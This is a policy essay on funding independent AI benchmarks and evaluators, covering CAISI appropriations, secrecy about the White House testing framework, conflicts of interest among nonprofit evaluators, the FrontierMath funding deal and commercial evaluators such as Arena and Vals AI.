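In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed its duties under the AI Action Plan, which include developing the science of measuring AI models as well as building and updating tests for national security. NIST also works with other governments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions, and NIST reports joint work between the British institute and its American counterpart. Governments need shared methods because they can compare scores only if they ran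 their tests in a similar way.

American standards for AI testing are mostly voluntary. The United States has a century-old measurement agency that can write detailed testing methods, but it can't make developers follow them. European law already obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the AI Office can penalise a provider for poor testing. But the law is vague about how to test, so the office has less guidance to draw on when it defines good testing.

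### What Congress has given CAISI

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST that the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. Its finances are a good test of whether a government can provide steady funding, because CAISI has broad support in Congress but still doesn't know its budget.

Congress funds programmes in two stages. An authorisation sets up a programme in law and states how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation then lets the agency spend money. A programme can have a large authorisation and receive nothing, so only appropriations count as funding.

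For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated some money for AI work at NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* records that President Trump signed the act on January 23, 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying statement, which directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million through CAISI, so CAISI could receive less than $10 million. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. The full $10 million would cover a fifth of what TELOS would cost for a year.

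Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure but put the question off.

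Obernolte had already proposed the larger sum in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft with a section on CAISI. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. IFP has also campaigned for more money, and compares the cost of a capable CAISI to the price of one F-35A fighter. Its suggestions include a bigger appropriation, moving existing NIST funds and creating a foundation that could raise private money for staff and partnerships.

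The amounts being discussed for actual spending in fiscal 2027 are much lower. The White House requested an extra $17 million for AI at NIST, part of it to expand CAISI, according to a NIST budget presentation (2026). The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14%. That cut could hurt testing even if CAISI grows, because NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, runs AITE.

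In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's accompanying report allows CAISI up to $15 million, but NIST would have to use part of that for grants on the security and location-tracking of AI chips, so the increase for testing would be less than the apparent $5 million.

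The Senate is further behind. A version of its bill printed on November 12 was still a draft for members and staff to use before a committee vote (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The summary in the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

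| Measure | Sum for CAISI | Type | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act | Up to $10m | Appropriation | Law |
| White House request for 2027 | Part of an extra $17m for AI at NIST | Proposed appropriation | Request |
| House spending bill for 2027 | Up to $15m, including chip grants | Proposed appropriation | Approved in committee |
| House Science bill | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Proposed authorisation | Approved in committee |
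| Obernolte's amendment | $100m a year | Proposed authorisation | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | Proposed authorisation | Discussion draft |

Fiscal 2027 began in October without a full-year budget. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that a stopgap law provides funding only until December 11, 2026, and that Congress is still negotiating. Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, which is awkward for CAISI because its costs rise with each new generation of models. It can hardly promise an outside group three years of funding for new benchmark items when its own budget is uncertain after December 11.

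### Changing priorities and slow purchasing

A government's priorities can change faster than a benchmark's users would like. CAISI's name no longer includes the word "safety," and the House bill would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The duties NIST listed in March include removing references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework and, where appropriate, publishing tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The current administration assigned those tasks, and a later one could easily cancel them.

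A law such as Obernolte's would help protect the office, because abolishing an office that Congress has created is harder than closing one that exists by executive decision. It would protect the office's work less, since officials can keep the office and change what it measures. Commissioning a benchmark from an outside group has an advantage here, because a group that owns the benchmark and publishes the code can look for another funder when the government loses interest, as long as the original contract allows this.

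Governments also buy slowly. TELOS would take three months to choose its problems, and the best score on FrontierMath rose more than tenfold in about that time. By the end of a year-long contract, an agency could receive a test written to challenge models that developers have already replaced. IFP proposes copying fast-moving public programmes such as Operation Warp Speed, which developed Covid vaccines, and freeing the office from rigid hiring rules. But that freedom depends on Congress. The House Science bill limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the cap.

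Changing what agencies contract for would help more than speeding up the contracting. An agency could pay a group to supply new questions every few months, with their difficulty based on the latest models' performance. It would then go through the slow purchasing process once and receive new questions for several years. TELOS's plan to support existing benchmarks could work the same way.

### Access to models and secrecy about results

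Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it. Testing a model earlier, when the results could still affect whether it is released, requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. In the United States, AITE is voluntary, and the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is officially voluntary too. A testing office that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass them.

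Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it, including to source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's goodwill. But the access will be of little use unless the AI Office has enough skilled staff and money to test the model thoroughly.

The most serious objection to the American approach at present is its secrecy. Hsiao reported in June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House finished its pre-release testing framework soon afterwards. In August, Constantin reported that officials would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would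 start to use it (*The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it agreed with the government on which ones to look for, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce the key records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full, saying they couldn't reasonably separate out any part for release. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models",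 dated July 31.

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A detailed test of help with biological weapons could help an attacker, and published questions soon end up in training data. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations and privileged advice. The last exemption normally covers discussion before a decision, so it is odd to apply it to a framework that officials had described as finished.

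The nonprofit asked for the text of the framework, the terms the government offers companies in a related clearinghouse, the names of its "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the arrangement. It did not ask for test questions. Some of the text may be sensitive, but disclosing the legal authority for a voluntary programme seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or cheat on a test.

Secret testing can protect the public if officials act on what they find. But a hospital or a state regulator can't use the results, and outside researchers can't check whether the tests were sound. Taxpayers would be funding a service for the federal government and the companies involved, a much narrower benefit than advocates of public benchmarks promise. AITE shows that an agency can keep its questions secret and still publish its methods and scores. More money for CAISI wouldn't make its methods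 and scores public unless Congress also required the office to publish them.

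## The case for nonprofits and foundations

A government can keep test results secret or change what it measures after an election, and a company has an interest in how its own models score. Some people therefore want benchmarks to come from organisations outside both. Jensen and Reynolds make the most direct case for this in *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They say benchmarking should be free of both government and industry interests, and they ask America's foundations to pay for it.

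### Why outsiders, and why several of them

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that citizens of a democracy could achieve almost nothing alone and that voluntary associations protected them from despotism. Jensen and Reynolds see benchmarking as a new kind of association, in which universities, think tanks and local groups help decide what to test and publish the results.

Their case rests partly on incentives. A company makes money by overpromising, and an agency that has already adopted an AI system would rather not discover that the system is unreliable. They criticise federal guidance that lets the "independent" reviewer of a high-impact system work for the agency that uses it.

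The case also rests on expertise. The authors' own lab at CSIS built a benchmark of foreign policy crises and found that some models, including DeepSeek V2 and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended force more often than others. Questions about how to handle a border crisis have no agreed correct answers, so people who know the subject have to decide which patterns are worrying. Both a defence ministry that wants to use a model and the company selling it are badly placed to do this alone.

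Jensen and Reynolds call for several large initiatives instead of one, mainly so that no narrow interest can take over the field. Having several funders also makes support more continuous. Suppose three foundations support a benchmark, and each has a one-in-five chance of dropping out in a given year. If they decide independently, at least one drops out in about half of all years, but all three do so in fewer than one year in a hundred. With only one such foundation, the benchmark would lose all its funding one year in five. The protection disappears if all three foundations get their money from the same source, such as shares in AI companies, because a fall in those shares would affect them all at once.

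Having several benchmarks also helps users spot a bad one. If three groups separately test whether models give safe medical advice, and a model does well on only one of the tests, a hospital has reason to ask what that test left out. But each benchmark needs its own experts and upkeep, and a developer can quote whichever score makes its model look best.

Jensen and Reynolds want legislators to help fund nonprofit benchmarking, and they expect companies to supply computing and technical help. Reynolds repeated the request for federal money in CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*. In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the same lab invites partners from industry and government to help build a set of military benchmarks. So "free of government and industry" seems to mean that neither controls the questions or the results, even if both contribute money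 or other help. This kind of independence is more practical than refusing the money, but harder for outsiders to check.

Independence from the state and business also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Jensen and Reynolds acknowledge that the Nazi party co-opted many of Weimar Germany's civic associations.

### What a project grant pays for

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, has already funded benchmarks on a large scale. In November 2023, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It expected to give each project $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years, including money for computing. By the time it closed the call in July 2024, it had granted $25 million, which is half the proposed budget for the TELOS pilot.

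Applicants had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions, some hard enough to take a specialist several hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, since a test on which models jump from near zero to near perfect gives little warning.

The money produced useful tests quickly. The British and American government institutes used two of the funded benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for cybersecurity, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But when Open Philanthropy opened a second call in early 2025, it warned in its *Request for Proposals* that some relevant benchmarks were already saturated or close to it. It gave LAB-Bench as an example, because a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. The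 second call opened about 15 months after the first, so a two-year grant from the first would still have been running.

Neither the eligibility rules of the first call nor the required criteria of the second included a maintenance plan. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to the second call to hold back a private test set, which may keep a benchmark useful for longer but doesn't fund its maintenance. It responded to saturation mainly by seeking new and harder benchmarks.

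A benchmark that cost $1 million to build would need $300,000 a year in upkeep at the 30% yearly wear assumed for TELOS. That is the size of the smallest grant in the first call, and the benchmark's makers would have to win one every year for work that produces no new benchmark. For a benchmark of this size, the time limit on grants is a bigger obstacle than the amount, because a $3 million grant could in principle cover construction and more than six years of upkeep, but the funder expected grants to last two years at most.

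There is little direct evidence on how many benchmarks lapse when their grants end. Interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that many would, since most of the developers they interviewed planned no updates. Jensen and Reynolds ask foundations for long-term commitments, partly because funders can change priorities quickly. Donations that aren't tied to a project would also help. CSIS used such donations to pay for Jensen and Reynolds' report.

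A funder's priorities also determine what doesn't get measured. Open Philanthropy's first call excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and tests of models' values, ethics or fairness. This was sensible, because it wanted to know what agents could do when they didn't refuse. But if it were the only large funder, nobody would pay for tests of safe behaviour. That gap is a stronger argument for having several funders than the risk of one dropping out.

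### Organisations that outlast a grant

A benchmark is more likely to last when an organisation exists partly to maintain it. The ARC Prize Foundation is built around one family of puzzles, so it has a strong reason to write a new version when the old one stops being useful. A university team has much less reason to do so once it has published its paper. The federal hub that the foundation proposed would combine public and private funding, which suggests it doesn't expect private money to be enough for the whole field.

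Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is adding a benchmark to its existing work. In a trial earlier this year, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and judge the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The charity scheduled its first report for mid-October 2026 and promised to publish the results in full.

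Full Fact already has trained fact-checkers, editorial standards and public recognition, which a new benchmark group would have to pay to develop. The daily work could still be expensive. If the charity put 100 questions to five models every day, it would collect 182,500 answers a year. At three minutes each, reading them all would take about 9,100 hours, or roughly five full-time staff. Automatic grading or sampling could reduce this considerably, but someone would still have to update the correct answers as the facts changed. Asking the same questions every day lets Full Fact notice when a model's answers change, but it also makes it easier for developers to tune their models to the test.

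The EvalEval Coalition relies on volunteers and on its hosts, Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Its members work on how researchers document and report evaluations. Their projects, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, include Every Eval Ever, a shared format and repository for results. Volunteers can sustain this more easily than a set of expert-written questions, which can become too easy as models improve. But they would struggle to pay for repeated runs of an agent benchmark when each run costs thousands of dollars.

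Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, propose spreading the work across Latin America. Institutions there mostly use AI systems from elsewhere and have few ways to check whether these systems suit local conditions. For example, a model that learned to recognise crop pests from European and North American photographs may misidentify the insects on a Colombian coffee plant. The proposed LatamBoard would be a website where universities, public bodies, professional groups and companies publish open benchmarks and compare results. It would sort the benchmarks by task, subject and language, so that users could find, for example, a test of extracting medical information from Chilean Spanish.

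Daniel and colleagues identify a shortage of people who can write benchmarks as the main obstacle. A benchmark of Mexican health records needs a clinician to say what is correct, an engineer to write the scoring code, a statistician to choose a representative sample and a developer to make it run reliably. Few people can do all four jobs. They want tools that would let clinicians and other experts write benchmarks without the other three skills, but they say nobody has solved this yet.

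Contributors to LatamBoard would earn recognition and could use everyone else's benchmarks. Those benefits may well persuade a university to publish a test, but are less likely to persuade it to repair the test three years later. The paper describes benchmarks as "built once, and measured forever", which is too optimistic for any benchmark that leaks or saturates. Regional tests may stay useful for longer than famous ones, because frontier developers have less reason to optimise for them. Daniel and colleagues say there is no agreed answer on who would maintain the benchmarks or pay for the computing.

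Nonprofits that find steady funding often get it from donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes instead that AI companies contribute to a pooled fund. Critics of the plan could ask whether philanthropy is separate from those companies.

### Where the donations and the staff come from

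Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that nonprofit evaluators are often not independent of AI companies. Billionaires who invest in these companies also fund charities that help set up organisations describing themselves as independent evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Even a nonprofit evaluator may therefore owe its existence to people who would lose money if it damaged a company's reputation.

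The essay responded to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. It gives as one example the career of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and has worked at a research centre and a charity within the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member of METR who was a founding adviser at Transluce. Both are nonprofit evaluators in the Forum.

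Bak-Coleman imagines the same arrangement in the oil industry. If BP and Shell's investors funded a charity that then funded a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect BP and Shell, few people would regard the inspectors as independent. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman answers that oversight has to be believable to the public as well as honest, and that this structure makes it hard to believe, whatever the motives of the individuals involved.

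The evaluators' own statements support part of this. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and no AI developer gave it money directly. If the value of Anthropic employees' holdings halved and their gifts fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. METR also relies on donations, and AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

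Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar complaint about METR. The evaluator has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

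The essay maps connections between evaluators and leading companies, but none of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. The field is so small that almost anyone with the right skills will have worked with someone at a leading company. Still, the connections are close enough that a sceptical reader is entitled to ask for more than the evaluators' word.

### The evaluators' rules

In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum had already set out conditions for evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its own staff. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

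Under the letter's conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. Companies should admit several evaluators, let them publish their methods and disagreements, and not retaliate against them. The conditions also include funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but the letter doesn't identify a source.

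These rules deal well with direct control, but they allow donors to own shares in the company being tested, which is the arrangement that worries Bak-Coleman most.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses those that remain. The test is good because it covers friendships and future jobs as well as shares. But METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and Bak-Coleman, an outsider, suggests that a reasonable person would trust the assessment less.

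After the first essay appeared, people involved with the Forum directed Bak-Coleman to its more detailed standard, AEF-1. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, dates the standard to December 2025 in Transluce's *Governance*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
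- The standard bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could carry on.
- Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without the evaluator having to disclose them.

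The gap on employment has already mattered. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so it told readers more than the standard required. A contributor to a METR report that covered OpenAI had recently left that company, and the report's checklist didn't show that either.

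### What disclosure can settle

Better disclosure would close most of these gaps cheaply. The Forum could copy PNAS's 48-month rule, add a question about job talks and require evaluators to list large donors' stakes in AI companies. Readers would then not have to piece these facts together from staff biographies. Grantmakers can disclose conflicts too. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its first call that the person leading it was married to the founder of the organisation in which METR began. The same call listed METR's tasks as an example of eligible work. At Coefficient Giving, the legal team can also respond to a conflict by bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the grant investigator from the decision.

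Readers can't tell from a disclosure how much a conflict of interest changed the result. Disclosure also can't protect an evaluator that hopes to be invited back from pressure to please the company, because the company still decides who gets access. And a reader who learns that 38% of an evaluator's revenue comes from AI company employees may have no alternative with more independent funding.

How much this matters depends on whether other people can repeat the test. If a nonprofit publishes its questions, code and full results, a rival can rerun the benchmark, and a biased score should come to light whoever paid for it. An embedded evaluator's judgement of a company's internal systems is much harder to repeat, so the public has to trust the evaluator. A private test set falls in between, since outsiders can inspect the method but can't check the questions. Bak-Coleman's criticism is much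 more damaging for embedded evaluation than for open benchmarks. Even with an open benchmark, though, repeating the test won't reveal what the funder chose not to measure.

Having several funders would allow a more direct check. If evaluators with different funding assessed the same models, and those with donors from AI companies consistently reached more favorable conclusions, that would be evidence of bias. The Forum has already asked companies in its letter to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. But the comparison requires some evaluators that take no money from AI fortunes, and Transluce would have to replace at least 38% of its revenue to become one.

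## The case for making AI companies pay

Some of the money for independent testing already comes from AI companies indirectly, through employees who donate part of their holdings. Charging the companies directly would be simpler. A developer that releases a more capable model creates something new to test and makes existing tests less useful, but it doesn't have to pay to update them. Economists call such a cost an externality, and their standard remedy is to charge whoever causes it.

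Developers also have the money. If the six companies that have made commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, split the $50 million cost of the TELOS pilot equally, each would pay about $8.3 million. That is a sixth of Hugging Face's lower figure for the cost of training one frontier model. Unlike foundations, developers can also give evaluators access to unreleased models.

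In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that car buyers don't rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests, and that accredited outsiders audit public companies' accounts. AI safety claims, by contrast, still rest entirely on tests by the developer or by a vendor it has chosen, they say. That leaves out the British institute's work, but it fairly describes much of the field. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers turning to a new class of professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them".

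These arguments support charging developers and requiring them to give access, but they don't support letting developers choose the questions. A company that pays for a test will often want some say in what it covers.

### Tilting a benchmark without cheating

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang extend their model to show what that say is worth. A company can try to change an item's weight, ω:

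ω = ω⁰ + λ × ℓ × a

Here ω⁰ is the weight the item would have without interference, and ℓ is the company's effort to influence the benchmark's makers, for example by lobbying them or joining their committee. The term a indicates whether the item suits the company's strengths, and λ (lambda) measures how easily the makers can be swayed. If λ is zero, the company gains nothing by lobbying.

The company's payoff is the reward from its score minus what it spends on improving the model, tuning it to the test, and lobbying the benchmark's makers. It will keep lobbying until the extra points are worth no more than the extra spending needed to get them. So companies will lobby harder when more depends on the score, such as a large contract or permission to release a model, and when the makers are easier to sway.

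A benchmark's makers can change its weights without doing so openly, because including a question gives it a weight of one and leaving it out gives it a weight of zero. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions on programming and 50 on law. Model A answers 90% of the programming questions and 60% of the law questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 85%. B wins by 77.5% to 75%. A's developer, which is helping to pay for the benchmark, remarks that most customers use AI for programming. The makers replace ten law questions with ten programming questions, and if the models' accuracy on each subject stays the same, A wins by 78% to 76%.

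Every question in the new version is sound, the makers grade every answer correctly, and A's developer hasn't trained on the test. The developer's remark about customers may even be true. An outsider who checked the scores would find nothing wrong, because the bias is in the choice of questions. Safety tests can be biased in the same way. A developer whose model refuses dangerous requests in English but not in Swahili benefits from a test written only in English. Esposito and Zhang add that a test's maker can also help a company by choosing when to retire questions.

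The paper doesn't estimate λ for any real benchmark, so its model shows that companies have a motive but not how often they act on it. The model suggests checking how much control over the benchmark's items a funder gets.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, is the best-known case of a developer paying for a test and then quoting its own result. Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 25% along with its o3 model, up from an earlier best of under 2%. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until o3 came out. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

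Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set held back so that Epoch could check results independently. Epoch also said it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who was paying. Some of them might have declined to write questions for OpenAI.

Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a held-back set lets outsiders check, since a model that had memorised the other problems would do much worse on the held-back ones. But small sets reveal only large differences. On 50 held-back questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a model whose true ability was 18% could easily score 25%.

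Even a developer that keeps its promise learns something from reading the problems. It can see which areas of mathematics they cover, how long the solutions are and what form the answers take, and choose its training material accordingly, which its competitors can't do. A better contract would have included a written ban on training on the problems, required the funder to be named from the start and kept the solutions from OpenAI. These terms would not have raised the price of the benchmark, though OpenAI might have been less willing to pay for it.

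### Grants from a single company

Anthropic tried a more open way of paying for tests in 2024. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* invited outside organisations to propose tests for the company to fund. Anthropic's top priority was tests for the danger levels in its safety policy, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted tens of thousands of new science questions, tests in more languages, and controlled trials with thousands of people to measure how much a model helps them.

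The list covered areas that other funders had left out. Open Philanthropy's first call had excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, while Anthropic asked for tests of whether safeguards can pick out truly harmful answers. Anthropic also wanted tools that would let experts write tests without knowing how to code. Daniel and colleagues still considered this an unsolved problem two years later.

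But Anthropic set the topics and chose the proposals, and staff from several of its teams, including the one that looks for dangerous abilities, offered to help shape the tests. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches grants for developing new AI benchmark* reported that the company might also invest in or buy the most promising projects. Grantees who hope for that have a strong reason not to annoy the company. The call for proposals left out the total budget, who would own the tests, and whether grantees could publish results that Anthropic disliked.

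One of Anthropic's principles for a good safety test is that a high score should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic added that in most cases so far, experts had decided that a model's high score wasn't enough to worry them. They may well have been right, since early tests were often too easy. But ownership still matters, because a developer that pays for a test, fails it and then concludes that the test was too easy needs somebody else to confirm this.

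There is little public information about which tests the programme paid for, so it is hard to judge the programme by its results. A funder that wanted credit for helping the whole field could publish a list of its grants and their outcomes at almost no cost.

Companies that don't build frontier models also give grants. In *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026), Snorkel, which sells data for training and testing AI, announced $3 million for open benchmarks. Selected teams get money, help from Snorkel's researchers or expert-written data, and partners such as Hugging Face and Together AI add advice and computing credits. Snorkel picks teams every quarter, which is much faster than government procurement usually is. It wants tests in which agents work in messy environments, take hundreds or thousands of steps and produce work that no simple pass-or-fail check can grade.

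Snorkel has less reason than Anthropic to favour a particular model, though it gains if the field decides that AI needs more expert-written data, which harder benchmarks make more likely. But because the benchmarks are open, Snorkel has no private access to the questions, and anyone can check whether they are fair. The bigger limits are that the whole programme is smaller than the budget for a single TELOS benchmark, and that the money is for research and development, with no mention of upkeep.

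### Sharing the cost among competitors

If several developers fund a benchmark together, none of them can easily bias it in its own favor. In the earlier example, A's developer would ask for ten more programming questions and B's developer would object.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, collects dues from its corporate members and runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on their replies to prompts about hazards such as violent crime. MLCommons publishes practice prompts but keeps the official ones secret, so paying dues doesn't let a developer see the prompts that decide its grade.

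Rivalry gives much less protection when a question would embarrass every member. If all the leading chatbots give bad advice in long emotional conversations, no member gains by having the benchmark cover such conversations. Relative grading can also hide a shared fault. In the first version of AILuminate, released in December 2024, most grades depended on how a chatbot compared with a reference built from existing models. Such a grade can help a buyer avoid the worst product, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether any product is safe enough. A consortium is therefore likely to be better at ranking its members fairly than at finding a danger they share.

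Developers can also pool money and have someone else distribute it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, did this in 2023 with its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial funding at more than $10 million, mainly for new ways of evaluating models. Philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, supplied part of it. The total was well under half of what Open Philanthropy granted in its first call, although the Forum's members included some of the richest companies in the world.

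The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first, and Tech Policy Press recommends the same structure for its own proposed pooled fund. An outside administrator also reduces the antitrust risk of competitors pooling money. Under the Tech Policy Press plan, evaluators would have to show good security and experience in red-teaming, and they would use methods from an approved list that could change over time. Industry, academics and nonprofits would help write these rules, so developers could still try to influence the list of methods, though they would lose their say over individual grants. Requiring experience also favours established evaluators, many of whom have the ties to AI companies that worry Bak-Coleman.

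### Evaluators with investors and customers

Developers already spend more on buying evaluations than on any of these grants. Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Developers quote the resulting ranking when they release models, though critics have disputed its fairness. Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualized sales had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). That is ten times the most that CAISI could receive from Congress for fiscal 2026.

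Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company says developers use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena therefore ranks companies publicly and sells some of them information that could help them rise in the ranking.

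Vals AI is smaller and tests professional work, such as legal research and financial analysis. Krishnan (2026), one of its founders, announced in *Series A* that it had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation. Krishnan also said that revenue was already eight times the total for 2025 and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited its results. Krishnan didn't disclose in the announcement how much of the revenue comes from those companies, although Transluce publishes that kind of figure for its donors.

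Vals AI divides the questions for most of its own benchmarks into three sets. It publishes a small one as a sample, licenses a larger private one to companies for internal use, and keeps the test set to itself. It also gives customers statistical evidence that scores on the licensed set match scores on the test set.

This protects the exact questions well, but it also lets a developer buy good practice material. If a developer works on its model until its score on the licensed financial questions rises from 60% to 75%, the model's public score will probably rise too. If the model has become better at finance, buyers have lost nothing. If it has instead learned what Vals AI's graders reward in a spreadsheet, the public score now overstates its ability, although no test question has leaked. A competitor without a licence also looks worse by comparison. Vals AI could deal with most of this by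 marking the licensees on its leaderboard.

Commercial evaluators have a much better record on upkeep than the academic developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Vals AI dropped its CorpFin benchmark in May because it no longer separated models well enough, and replaced it with a test of building models in Excel. Vals AI has a commercial reason to replace such benchmarks, since customers won't pay for a test that every model passes.

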